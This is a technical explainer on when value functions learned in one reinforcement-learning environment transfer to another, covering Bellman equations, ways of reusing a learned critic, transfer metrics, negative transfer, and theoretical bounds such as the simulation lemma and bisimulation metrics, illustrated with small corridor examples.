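# When a Value Function Learned in One Reinforcement-Learning Environment Transfers to Another

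## What a value function is and how it can be reused

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many of its algorithms use a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation. For example, a chess program uses one when it rates a position as nearly won. Learning a value function usually takes a lot of experience, and *An Introduction to Intertask Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor and Stone, 2011) gives two examples of the harm this can do: a physical robot wears out while it trains, and an agent learning to run a company's operations may lose money. Researchers are therefore interested in transfer, which means learning a value function in one environment (the source) and using it in another (the target).

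Whether a value function learned in one environment works in another depends on what the environments share and how the function is used. An agent can use it to choose actions without further training, or as a better starting point for more learning. Success in one of these uses is only weak evidence that the function will succeed in the other.

### The environment as a decision process

Researchers usually formalise an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. A transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s,a,s')$ gives the number the agent receives for that transition. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that each state contains everything about the past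 that affects the future.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's way of acting: the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from time $t$ produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The state-value function $V$ is the return to expect from a state under a given policy. The action-value function $Q$ is the return to expect after taking a particular action first and following the policy from then on:

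$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a].$$

A robot is in a corridor with two cells, "far" and "near", and a charging dock at the right-hand end. Moving right from the near cell reaches the dock, gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Every other move gives no reward, and moving left from the far cell leaves the robot where it is. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if the robot always moves right, the near cell has value 10 and the far cell 9. Bumping into the left wall once and then heading right has value 8.1, so $Q(\text{far}, \text{left}) = 8.1$, while $Q(\text{far}, \text{right}) = 9$. If the policy changes to picking each direction by coin toss in the same corridor, the values fall to about 7.9 for the near cell and 6.5 for the far cell.

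These numbers hang together. The value of a state must equal the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. This is the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\big].$$

A version for the best possible policy replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big].$$

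Given $Q^*$, an agent can act well by taking the action with the highest value in each state. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* that deriving a better policy from $V$ requires a model of the rewards and transitions, because the agent must work out where each action would take it. In transfer, a source $Q$ can therefore be used without a model but already includes the immediate consequences of actions in the source, whereas a source $V$ needs a model, which can be the target's.

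### Learning values from experience

The agent does not normally know $p$ or $r$, so it cannot just solve the Bellman equation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses the equation as a source of corrections instead. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the learner computes the TD error and shifts its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta.$$

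If the corridor robot starts with both values at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5, its first arrival at the dock raises the near cell's value to 5. The far cell's value stays at zero until the next run, when the robot steps from the far cell to the near one and the value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. In a corridor of a thousand cells, the reward would take a thousand runs to affect the value at the far end, which is much of the appeal of starting from a value function learned elsewhere. But wrong values spread in the same way, because TD learning adjusts each estimate toward another estimate.

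Large problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared Bellman error, where the Bellman error is the difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the reward plus the discounted next value, which should be equal. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* that this objective is fragile because the values can be inaccurate even when the Bellman error is small.

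An actor-critic method learns both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which approximates $V$ or $Q$. *Attend, Adapt and Transfer* (2015) describes a simple version in which the TD error $\delta$ trains the actor. When a step goes better than the critic estimated, $\delta$ is positive and the action just taken becomes more likely. In soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm common in robot simulations, the actor is instead trained to favor actions to which the critic assigns high $Q$. In both cases, errors in the critic affect what the actor learns, and therefore what experience is collected next.

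### What one number leaves out

The far cell's value of 9 came from a reward of 10, one step's delay and a robot that always moves right. A cell that gave a reward of 9 immediately and ended the run would also have value 9, as would one that ended the run with an even chance of a reward of 18 or 0. A value function combines reward, dynamics, discount and later policy into a single number for each state, so when one of them changes in the target environment, it can't be updated separately. Some methods divide the value function into parts that can be changed separately. *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) writes $Q(s,a)$ as a weighted sum of learned basis functions, so adapting to a new goal means changing only the weights.

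The policy is the easiest of the four ingredients to forget. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) isolated its effect by holding the environment fixed. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, two learners started with the same pretrained policy and continued training online, one with a Q-function pretrained on recorded data and the other with a random one. The pretrained Q-function brought little or no improvement. On some tasks it gave an early lead that faded, and on several it hurt performance.

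They argue that the pretrained critic estimates the value of continuing to follow the old policy, while online learning moves toward the values of a better one. To rule out a weak starting policy as the cause, they trained one to nearly 100 percent success and its critic to convergence. That critic still ranked actions slightly differently from the critic of a fully trained online policy. They also tried three ways of pushing the critic toward better actions before online training, and none made a difference. These experiments involve no second environment, so they are not evidence about transfer between environments, but they do show that a value function can become inaccurate when only the policy changes.

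### Forms of reuse

In the simplest form of reuse, the learner in the target environment starts with all the Q-values from the source's table, or all the weights of the source's network, and trains from there. Narvekar and colleagues describe the effect as a bias on early exploration and action choice. If the two environments have different state variables or actions, an inter-task mapping must first translate between them.

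It is also possible to copy only part of a value function. In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition*, He, Romero-Cano and colleagues (2026) copy only the first layer of the critic. They reason that the first layer handles inputs that all their tasks share, whereas deeper layers assemble values specific to one task. The deeper layers and the whole actor start from random weights, and every layer then trains on the target. In *Matrix-Space Reinforcement Learning for Reusing Local Transition Geometry*, Zhang, Joe-Wong and Lan (2026) copy the branch of their network that maps a matrix, a statistical summary of the steps taken so far, to a value. The policy and the parts that read observations and produce actions are new in the target.

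A third option is to leave the source critic unchanged and use it to guide a new learner. In reward shaping, for example, the learner trains on the target's reward plus a bonus. If the bonus is $\gamma V_{\text{source}}(s') - V_{\text{source}}(s)$, a step toward a state with a high source value brings extra reward immediately. Taylor and Stone discuss a 2006 method by Konidaris and Barto that learns its shaping bonus from sensors the agent has in every task, such as one that detects a beacon's direction. If the target task instead rewards moving away from the beacon, the learned bonus is useless or harmful.

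Finally, the agent can use the source critic directly to choose actions. It computes the source $Q$ for each candidate action and takes the action with the highest value. Dong and colleagues select actions this way within a single environment, where the candidates are a batch of actions that the policy proposes and slightly edited versions of them.

| Form of reuse | What target data change | Kind of transfer |
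|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole table or network | All the copied values | Source-augmented |
| Copy one layer or branch | The copied part and the new parts around it | Source-augmented |
| Keep the source critic fixed as an adviser | A separate learner; the adviser stays as it was | Source-augmented |
| Rank actions with the source critic | Nothing | Zero-shot |

Reuse of a value function is zero-shot if no learning from target data takes place. In the zero-shot test in *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, all learned parameters stay frozen, and the agent receives a description of the new goal and acts without gradient steps or additions to its store of experience. The paper treats updating the weights by TD error as a separate, later phase. Zhang and colleagues describe what they transfer as an initialisation, not a zero-shot controller.

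A source critic that ranks target actions well may still be a poor starting point for learning, and vice versa, because ranking requires only the right order, while learning also depends on how large the errors are. Suppose the true target values of two actions are 1.0 and 0.9. A source critic that gives them 10 and 9 always picks the right action, but every estimate is ten times too large, and TD learning must bring them all down. A source critic that gives 0.90 and 0.95 picks the wrong action at first but needs only a small correction. According to Taylor and Stone, the inventors of a method for copying Q-values hypothesised that the copied values could help if either the best source action corresponds to the best target action, as with the first critic, or the average values already have the right magnitude, as with the second.

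Taylor and Stone describe an example from Keepaway, a simulated football game in which one team tries to keep the ball. Q-values copied to a larger game gave players little or no initial advantage because the values were wrong for that game, but the players still learned faster.

### Measuring the benefit

Let $h(t)$ be the agent's performance, say its success rate, after $t$ steps of training in the target. Four measures recur in the literature:

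- Jumpstart is the gain before any target training, $h_{\text{transfer}}(0) - h_{\text{scratch}}(0)$.
- The area under the learning curve (AUC) is performance accumulated over a fixed budget of target steps. Dividing by the budget turns it into an average.
- Time to threshold is the first $t$ at which $h(t)$ reaches a chosen level $\tau$.
- Final performance is $h$ at the end of the budget, or the level at which the curve flattens out.

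In practice, researchers sample the curve. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) tests the agent over 50 episodes before training and again after every 1 percent of training, then averages the recorded points to estimate AUC. The terminology is not fully settled. Taylor and Stone use "transfer ratio" for the ratio of the two learners' total rewards, while *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, uses it for the ratio of their final performances.

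The measures can disagree about the same pair of runs. Here are two invented learning curves, as success rates:

| Target steps | 0 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With source values | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| From scratch | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The learner with source values has a jumpstart of 0.40 but finishes 0.30 below the learner from scratch. It reaches a threshold of 0.5 in half as many steps (25,000 against 50,000) but never reaches 0.8. Its AUC is slightly better, 0.53 against 0.48, but that ranking depends on the training budget. If both curves stay flat for another 100,000 steps, the averages become 0.56 and 0.67, and the learner from scratch has the higher AUC. The 2020 survey notes that early measures such as jumpstart test how well knowledge generalises, whereas final performance and accumulated reward test mastery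 of the target. Time to threshold can test either, depending on how high the threshold is.

Negative transfer means doing worse with source knowledge than from scratch under the same target budget. As the invented curves show, a claim of negative transfer must specify the measure and the budget. Some cases are clear enough without much statistical analysis. Taylor and Stone cite harm from training players first on Giveaway, where the aim is to lose the ball as fast as possible, and then moving their Q-values to Keepaway. The evidence is weaker for a pick-and-place task with an obstacle, where He and colleagues found a mean success rate of 0.57 with the copied layer and 0.67 from scratch. With three runs each and standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.22, the difference only hints at negative transfer.

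Wołczyk and colleagues use a normalised version of AUC that puts gains and losses on one scale:

$$\mathrm{FT} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{scratch}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{scratch}}}.$$

On this transfer score, 0 means no benefit over training from scratch and 1 is the maximum. Wołczyk and colleagues tested 100 ordered pairs of simulated robot tasks and found that starting the second task with the first task's critic scored 0.20 on average. When they froze the body of the copied network and trained only its output layer, the average fell to −1.29, and the effect was negative in all 100 pairs. For a task with a from-scratch AUC of 0.6, a score of −1.29 means an AUC of about 0.08, which is close to learning nothing. Two versions of source-augmented transfer can therefore have opposite effects on average, even when they copy the same weights. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that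 the frozen body increases the critic's Bellman errors, which in turn harms the actor's training.

### The matched baseline

All these measures are comparisons, so a badly chosen baseline can create an apparent gain or hide a real one. The fair baseline is a learner with the same architecture, algorithm, settings and target budget, but with randomly initialised value parameters. Across five families of simulated control tasks, Zhang and colleagues' method with source pretraining had an average normalised AUC of 0.73, against 0.57 for the strongest established method trained from scratch. Their own architecture trained from scratch reached 0.65, so half of the 0.16 difference came from the architecture and half from source pretraining. Even without pretraining, their architecture beat the best pretrained rival, which scored 0.63.

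An unmatched comparison can also understate the effect. He et al. report that their copied layer raised success on an obstacle version of a sliding task by 11 percentage points, from 0.84 to 0.95. But 0.84 is the success rate of SAC, the best standard algorithm on that task. Their method builds on truncated quantile critics, which scored 0.73 when trained from scratch, so the gain over the same algorithm is 22 points.

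A pretrained network may outperform a matched learner trained from scratch simply because it has had more training. To test this, Zhang and colleagues pretrained the same branch on the same source data for the same time, but shuffled the value targets so that they no longer matched their situations. The average AUC dropped to 0.59, below the 0.65 of training from scratch, so the extra training helped only when the branch had learned the right values.

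Narvekar and colleagues call it weak transfer when the evaluation ignores the time spent training on the source, and strong transfer when it includes that time. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Taylor and Stone imagine a source identical to the target, where transfer looks very effective if only target steps are counted but gains almost nothing if all steps are counted. The

 amount of source training also depends heavily on the task chosen. In He and colleagues' work, a simple reaching task takes 20,000 steps to train and a pushing task takes a million. They note that if one source is reused for ten targets, each target accounts for only a tenth of the source's training.

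## Theory: which differences between environments change the values

Picture a corridor of five cells in a row. The agent can move left or right. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives nothing, and moving left from cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. With a discount of 0.9, the optimal values of cells 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The optimal action-values are:

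| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Left | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 |

Suppose an agent has learned the source values exactly, so that any error in the target comes from the difference between the environments, not from poor training. To act zero-shot in the target, it can take the action with the highest source $Q$, or it can use a model of the target to choose the action with the highest target reward plus discounted source $V$ of the next cell.

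### One change at a time

**Larger or smaller rewards.** If the target's rewards are ten times larger, so are its optimal values. The source $Q$ values are then all too small, but they still rank moving right above moving left, so the agent acts optimally. The source $V$ also works in this case, but it fails if the target's rewards are ten times smaller. In cell 4, the agent then compares 0.1 for entering the goal with 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for stepping back to cell 3, so it steps back, returns to cell 4 and repeats this forever. This happens because the calculation adds a reward on the target's scale to a value on the source's scale. The source $Q$ still works because all its values are on the same scale.

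**Swapped action labels.** Now the command "right" moves the agent left, and vice versa. Each cell is still the same number of steps from the goal, so $V$ is unchanged. But an agent that follows the source $Q$ keeps choosing "right", walks to cell 1 and stays there against the wall. An agent that uses the source $V$ with a model of the target acts optimally, because the model includes what the commands now do.

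Suppose the goal moves from cell 5 to cell 1, so that the reward and the end of the episode are now at cell 1 and cell 5 is an ordinary cell with a wall behind it. The optimal values of cells 2 to 5 are now 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The source values of cells 2 to 4 are off by at most 0.19, and cell 3's is exactly right, but an agent that follows the source $Q$ moves in the wrong direction from all three. An agent that uses the source $V$ with a target model reaches the goal only from cell 2, where the reward is one step away. From anywhere else, it ends up moving back and forth between cells 3 and 4. Successor features, which store where a policy leads separately from the reward in each place, are designed for changes of this kind.

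**A bonus for every step.** The goal is back in cell 5, and the reward for every move is now 0.2 higher. Entering the goal from cell 4 gives a reward of 1.2 and ends the episode. Avoiding the goal forever gives a discounted return of 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + … = 2. The best policy is now never to enter the goal, but an agent that follows the source values goes straight to it. The best policy changes only when the bonus exceeds 1/9, or about 0.11. In a task that never ends, adding any constant $c$ to every reward raises all values by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and doesn't change their ranking. Here the bonus can change the ranking because the agent can choose how many times to collect it.

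The returns from cell 4 show how differently the two kinds of value function can fare:

| Change in the target | Best possible | Source $Q$ | Source $V$ with target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards × 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rewards ÷ 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Action labels swapped | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goal moved to cell 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 added to every step | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

### Discount, horizon and later policy

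Values can change even if the rewards and transitions stay the same. A version of the original corridor with a second exit shows this. Entering cell 1 also ends the episode, with a reward of 0.6. From cell 2, going left is worth 0.6 and going right is worth 0.81, so right is better.

If the target uses a discount of 0.7 instead of 0.9, going right is worth only 0.49 and left becomes better. In the one-exit corridor, the same change would shrink the values but keep their order, because there is no nearer reward. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) bounds the value gap between environments that differ only in their discount. For rewards between 0 and 1, a simple bound of this kind is that raising the discount from $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_2$ increases a policy's value by at most $1/(1-\gamma_2) - 1/(1-\gamma_1)$. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 can therefore increase the value by as much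 as 90.

A time limit has a similar effect. An agent in cell 2 needs three steps to reach cell 5, so going right is worth nothing when only two steps remain. The cell's value now depends on how many steps remain, and a value function without that number as an input cannot represent the different values.

Finally, suppose that after its first move from cell 2 the agent chooses left or right by coin toss at every step. Going right is then worth about 0.54, less than the 0.6 on the left, so the exact $Q$ for this policy is higher for left, although the optimal $Q$ is higher for right. Most of the theorems below are about optimal values, so they do not directly cover a critic whose training in the source environment stopped early.

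### A bound on the value gap

To find how far apart the optimal values of two slightly different environments can be, suppose the source and target share their states, actions and discount, and have rewards between 0 and 1. Let $r(s,a)$ be the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $e_R$ the largest difference in $r(s,a)$ between the environments, and $e_P$ the largest total-variation distance between their transition probabilities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

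Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other, and adding and subtracting a term, gives

$$Q^*_{\text{src}} - Q^*_{\text{tgt}} = (r_{\text{src}} - r_{\text{tgt}}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} (p_{\text{src}} - p_{\text{tgt}})\,V^*_{\text{src}}(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_{\text{tgt}}\,\big(V^*_{\text{src}}(s') - V^*_{\text{tgt}}(s')\big).$$

The reward term is at most $e_R$. In the middle term, values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so moving a share $e_P$ of the probability changes the expected value by at most $e_P/(1-\gamma)$. The last term is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap in $Q$, which we can call $\Delta$. So $\Delta \le e_R + \gamma e_P/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

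$$\max_{s,a}\big|Q^*_{\text{src}}(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{tgt}}(s,a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{e_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, e_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound is zero if the environments are identical, but it grows very quickly with the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, identical rewards and transitions that differ by just 0.01, it allows a gap of 99, which is almost uninformative because no value can exceed 100.

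Part of the problem is the proof. The bound has the same form as the simulation lemma, a standard result about running one policy in two environments. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, the usual argument lets a fresh share $e_P$ of the probability go astray at every step, which soon adds up to more than all of it. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-e_P)^t$, which shrinks toward zero but never goes below it. This yields

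$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-e_R}{1-\gamma(1-e_P)}.$$

In the example, the bound falls from 99 to about 50. The bound is stated for a fixed policy, but it also holds for optimal values, because the best policy in one environment can always be run in the other, where its value is lower by at most the bound.

Lobel and Parr also show that no formula using only $e_R$ and $e_P$ can improve on this one. A simple example has two states that each lead back to themselves, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with 0. If the target adds a 1 percent chance per step of moving from the good state to the bad one, the good state's value falls from 100 to about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from their result that better guarantees for learned simulators must come from training the simulator for a different objective,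 because a sharper analysis of the same gap cannot improve them.

Most pairs of environments are far from this worst case. Suppose each move in the one-exit corridor fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the agent in place. Both $e_R$ and $e_P$ are then 0.1, and with a discount of 0.9 the classical bound is 10, the largest value that rewards of at most 1 could produce. Even the tight formula gives 5.3. The true gap is about 0.03, and the source $Q$ still picks the right action in every cell. A slip barely changes the value because the agent stays in a cell worth almost as much as the one it was aiming for. Since $e_P$ doesn't account for this, a large bound is poor evidence that transfer will fail.

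### From wrong values to lost reward

A gap in values does not by itself cost the agent anything. It costs reward only when it leads to a worse action. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, bound this loss. Suppose the source $Q$ is within $e$ of the target's optimal $Q$ for every state and action, and the agent always takes the action with the highest source $Q$. If it takes $b$ where $a$ was best, the source $Q$ must rate $b$ at least as high as $a$. At worst it overrates $b$ by $e$ and underrates $a$ by $e$, so $b$ is worse by at most $2e$. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of the mistakes is at most

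$$2e + 2e\gamma + 2e\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

For a state-value function used with an exact model of the target, the bound is slightly smaller, $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$, because the errors are discounted by one more step. If the agent's estimates of the target's rewards are also off by up to $\alpha$, the bound grows by $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$.

In the corridor with swapped labels, the largest error in $Q$ is only 0.19, in cell 4, but it makes the agent lose its entire return. Singh and Yee also warn of the opposite case, where the discount is low and a policy that never reaches the goal may lose very little by this measure. At a discount of 0.1, the goal is worth only 0.001 from cell 1, so an agent that stays there forever loses only 0.001.

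For a fully trained source $Q$, Lobel and Parr show directly that the loss from running the source's best policy in the target is at most twice the value gap for a fixed policy. Moving from the target to the source can lower the value of the target's best policy and raise the value of the source's best policy, each by at most that gap. Plugging the bound on the value gap into the greedy-loss bound would give a looser result, with a third factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ on the transition term. But even the direct bound is weak at a discount of 0.99 and $e_P = 0.01$, where twice the tight bound on the gap is 99.5 out of 100.

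Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle (2023), in *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning*, prove a similar bound, in which the reward or transition term vanishes if that part of the environment stays the same. They also test the idea on a small four-room grid, starting Q-learning in two targets with the source's Q-values. Both targets move the goal and doorways, one more than the other. The source values help in both for about 125 evaluation episodes, and help more in the target closer to the source. This agrees with the direction of the theory, but a single toy problem can't show whether the size of the bound predicts anything.

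Calculating $e$ requires the target's optimal values, which the agent is trying to find. Singh and Yee therefore suggest using the Bellman error instead. If the source $V$ satisfies the target's optimal Bellman equation to within $\delta$ in every state, it is within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the target's optimal values. In the slippery corridor the largest such error is 0.01, so the source values can be off by at most 0.1. This bound is far closer to the true gap of 0.03 than the classical bound of 10, because it uses the actual values of the cells where the agent lands. Calculating the Bellman error requires the target's rewards and transitions, or enough samples to estimate them. Some methods that map one environment onto another minimise a related quantity, the cross-domain Bellman error.

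### Ranking and scale

Zero-shot use of a $Q$-function requires only that the best action have the highest value in each state the agent visits. The source $Q$ can be too high by 5 for every action in one state and by 50 for every action in another without changing what the agent does.

Accurate values are one way to get the order of actions right. If the best action in a state beats the second best by more than $2e$ according to the source $Q$, errors of size $e$ cannot reverse their order. The smallest such margin in the corridor is 0.073, in cell 1, so errors below 0.036 cannot change the best action in any cell. The slippery corridor's gap of about 0.03 is just under this limit. Long horizons make the condition harder to meet because the margins shrink while the possible errors grow. The margins shrink because, when the discount is close to 1, an agent that takes a wrong step can turn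 round and still collect nearly the full reward. In cell 4, the margin is 0.19 at a discount of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99.

Once the agent starts learning in the target, a wrong scale can spoil even a correct ranking. In the target that pays 0.1 instead of 1, the source $Q$ ranks the actions correctly zero-shot. But if the agent then learns from its first success with a learning rate of 0.5, the value of going right from cell 4 drops from 1 to 0.55, while the value of going left is still 0.81. The agent will now turn away from the goal until it has also learned that the other values are too high. An agent that started from zero would have had to correct an error of 0.1 in that cell instead of 0.9.

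It also matters whether the copied values are too high or too low. If the reward in the target is 10, the same first update raises the value of going right from 1 to 5.5, and the ranking of the actions doesn't change. If the environments differ only in the scale of their rewards, rescaling the copied values before learning would fix the problem, but the agent has to know the factor.

### Bisimulation metrics

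The quantities $e_R$ and $e_P$ describe a whole environment by its worst state, and they treat a slip into a neighbouring cell like a slip into a pit. Bisimulation metrics are finer. They come from *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup first presented in 2004 as a way to find smaller equivalents of large decision processes. Two states are close if each action gives similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a source state $s$ and a target state $s'$ as

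$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big\{ |r_{\text{src}}(s,a) - r_{\text{tgt}}(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_1\big(p_{\text{src}}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p_{\text{tgt}}(\cdot \mid s',a);\, d\big) \Big\}.$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, with $d$ as the distance between states. This makes the definition of $d$ circular, but applying it repeatedly, starting from zero everywhere, converges to a solution. Tao and colleagues prove that the optimal values of $s$ and $s'$ differ by at most $d(s,s')$, even if the two environments have different states. They also show that if the agent treats each target state as its matched source state, the source's best policy loses at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest distance between matched states. If the source policy is not optimal, the bound includes another term for that policy's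 own shortfall.

These metrics can be very pessimistic. In the original corridor, cells 3 and 4 have values of 0.9 and 1, but their bisimulation distance is 1.9. Going right gives a reward of 1 from cell 4 and 0 from cell 3, which contributes 1 to the distance. It also ends the episode from cell 4 but leads from cell 3 to cell 4, which contributes another 0.9. The metric adds these differences, although they mostly cancel out in the values, where a reward now counts nearly the same as one slightly later. Castro and Precup (2010) described this pessimism in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, where they used bisimulation distances to transfer actions from a small task to a large one, and they reported better transfer with variants designed to reduce it.

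The 2025 definition also compares actions by their labels. In the corridor with swapped labels, cell 4 is at a distance of 1.81 from its counterpart, although their optimal values are equal. A follow-up, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025), matches each action with the one that behaves most like it in the other environment, which reduces the distance in the swapped corridor to zero. However, the agent still needs to know which action corresponds to which to use the source $Q$, and the paper's bound on the loss includes a term for how well the chosen action mapping fits.

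Closeness in this sense is also limited to optimal values. *MICo* (2021) gives a counterexample for other policies. A policy can earn different amounts from two states that offer exactly the same prospects if it goes right in one and left in the other. Tao and colleagues have a version for a fixed policy, which averages rewards and transitions over the policy's actions.

Another problem is that the nearest source state may still be far from the target state. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze, where the agent walks down a long corridor to a junction. The source and target match almost everywhere, but the reward is up from the junction in the source and down in the target. A 2016 method by Song and colleagues pairs each target state with its closest source state and copies the Q-values. According to the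 paper's analysis, this method pairs the corridor cells and junctions with their counterparts, so the agent starts by walking to the wrong end. Each attempt takes longer in a longer corridor, so the agent can take arbitrarily long to unlearn the mistake, which is a case of negative transfer.

### Lipschitz continuity across environments

Lecarpentier and colleagues take a different approach, which avoids the need for a complete model of the target. They prove that optimal Q-values are Lipschitz continuous across environments with the same states and actions, meaning that the values cannot change faster than a certain distance between the environments. At each state and action, that distance starts from

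$$D_{sa} = |r_{\text{src}} - r_{\text{tgt}}| + \gamma \sum_{s'} V^*_{\text{src}}(s')\,|p_{\text{src}}(s' \mid s,a) - p_{\text{tgt}}(s' \mid s,a)|$$

and then adds the discounted distances at the states that follow. A difference in the chance of reaching a state counts in proportion to what the state is worth, so differences that involve only worthless states cost nothing. For the slippery corridor, a simple version that uses only the largest $D_{sa}$ bounds the gap at 1.9. That is much better than 10, though still far above the true 0.03. They prove similar results for the values of any fixed policy.

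LRMax uses the source values to set upper bounds on the values in the new environment. It builds on RMax, which assumes that any action it has not tried often enough is worth the maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and so keeps exploring those actions until it has enough data to estimate their values. LRMax replaces the maximum with the source value plus the distance between the two environments, whenever that is lower. If the environments are very different, the bound stays at the maximum and the agent learns as RMax would. With high probability, the bound is never below the true value, so the algorithm never rules out a good action by mistake. Transfer therefore provably does not worsen RMax's guarantee on how much experience it needs, whereas copying the Q-values directly offers no such protection.

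The distance depends on the target, which the agent does not know at first. For actions the agent has not yet explored, LRMax uses the largest difference that any environment could have, $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. This value, which is 19 at a discount of 0.9, is too large to lower the ceiling. Prior knowledge can lower the ceiling a great deal. If the designer knows that $D_{sa}$ never exceeds 0.1 among the tasks the agent will meet, the ceiling in a completely unexplored target is the source value plus 1 at the same discount.

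Lecarpentier and colleagues tested this on an 11-by-11 grid with three goal cells in one corner. The tasks differed in the goals' rewards, between 0.8 and 1, and in the chance of slipping, up to 0.1. LRMax benefited from the second task on, while an earlier method that takes the maximum over past Q-values did not benefit until the twelfth. Within a task, LRMax's returns started high, as the agent went straight to the places where it had found reward before, then fell as it explored the places it had not yet ruled out, and finally rose to the optimum. LRMax never did worse than RMax in these experiments. However, the tasks were very similar by design, and the algorithm keeps a table of all states and actions, so the result does not extend to critics that are neural networks.

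### What one must know about the target

All of these measures require some knowledge of the target, and the more a measure can promise before learning begins, the more it tends to require:

| Measure | Needed from the target | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reward and transition gaps | Limits on both gaps over all states and actions | A bound on the value gap, often empty |
| Bellman error of the source $V$ | Rewards and transitions in every state, or samples of them | A bound on the error of the source values |
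| Bisimulation distance | A full model, or many samples of every action in every state | Bounds on the value gap and on the loss of a transferred policy |
| Lipschitz distance in LRMax | The same states and actions as the source; a limit on the differences helps | A ceiling on the target's values that falls as the agent explores |
| Measured benefit of transfer | A partial or complete run of the transfer itself | The actual gain, but only afterwards |

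Tao and colleagues give a formula for how many samples are enough to estimate the bisimulation distances to a chosen accuracy, and the number can be very large. For a five-cell corridor with a discount of 0.9, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, it is about 37 million samples of each action in each cell, in both environments. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer samples would usually be enough. But an agent could learn the corridor from scratch in a few dozen runs, and when the target is quick to learn, there is little point in first measuring how similar it is to the source.

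Comparing learned models takes less computation and doesn't require solving the target environment. Alam and colleagues collect data with a random policy in both environments, train neural networks to predict rewards and next states, and use the prediction errors to measure how much the environments differ. On a simulated running robot, the measured difference in dynamics grew steadily as they increased the damping in its joints, and the measured difference in rewards was largest when they reversed the reward for running forward. These scores don't provide any bounds, however, and the researchers caution that a random policy may never reach the parts of a complex task that matter.

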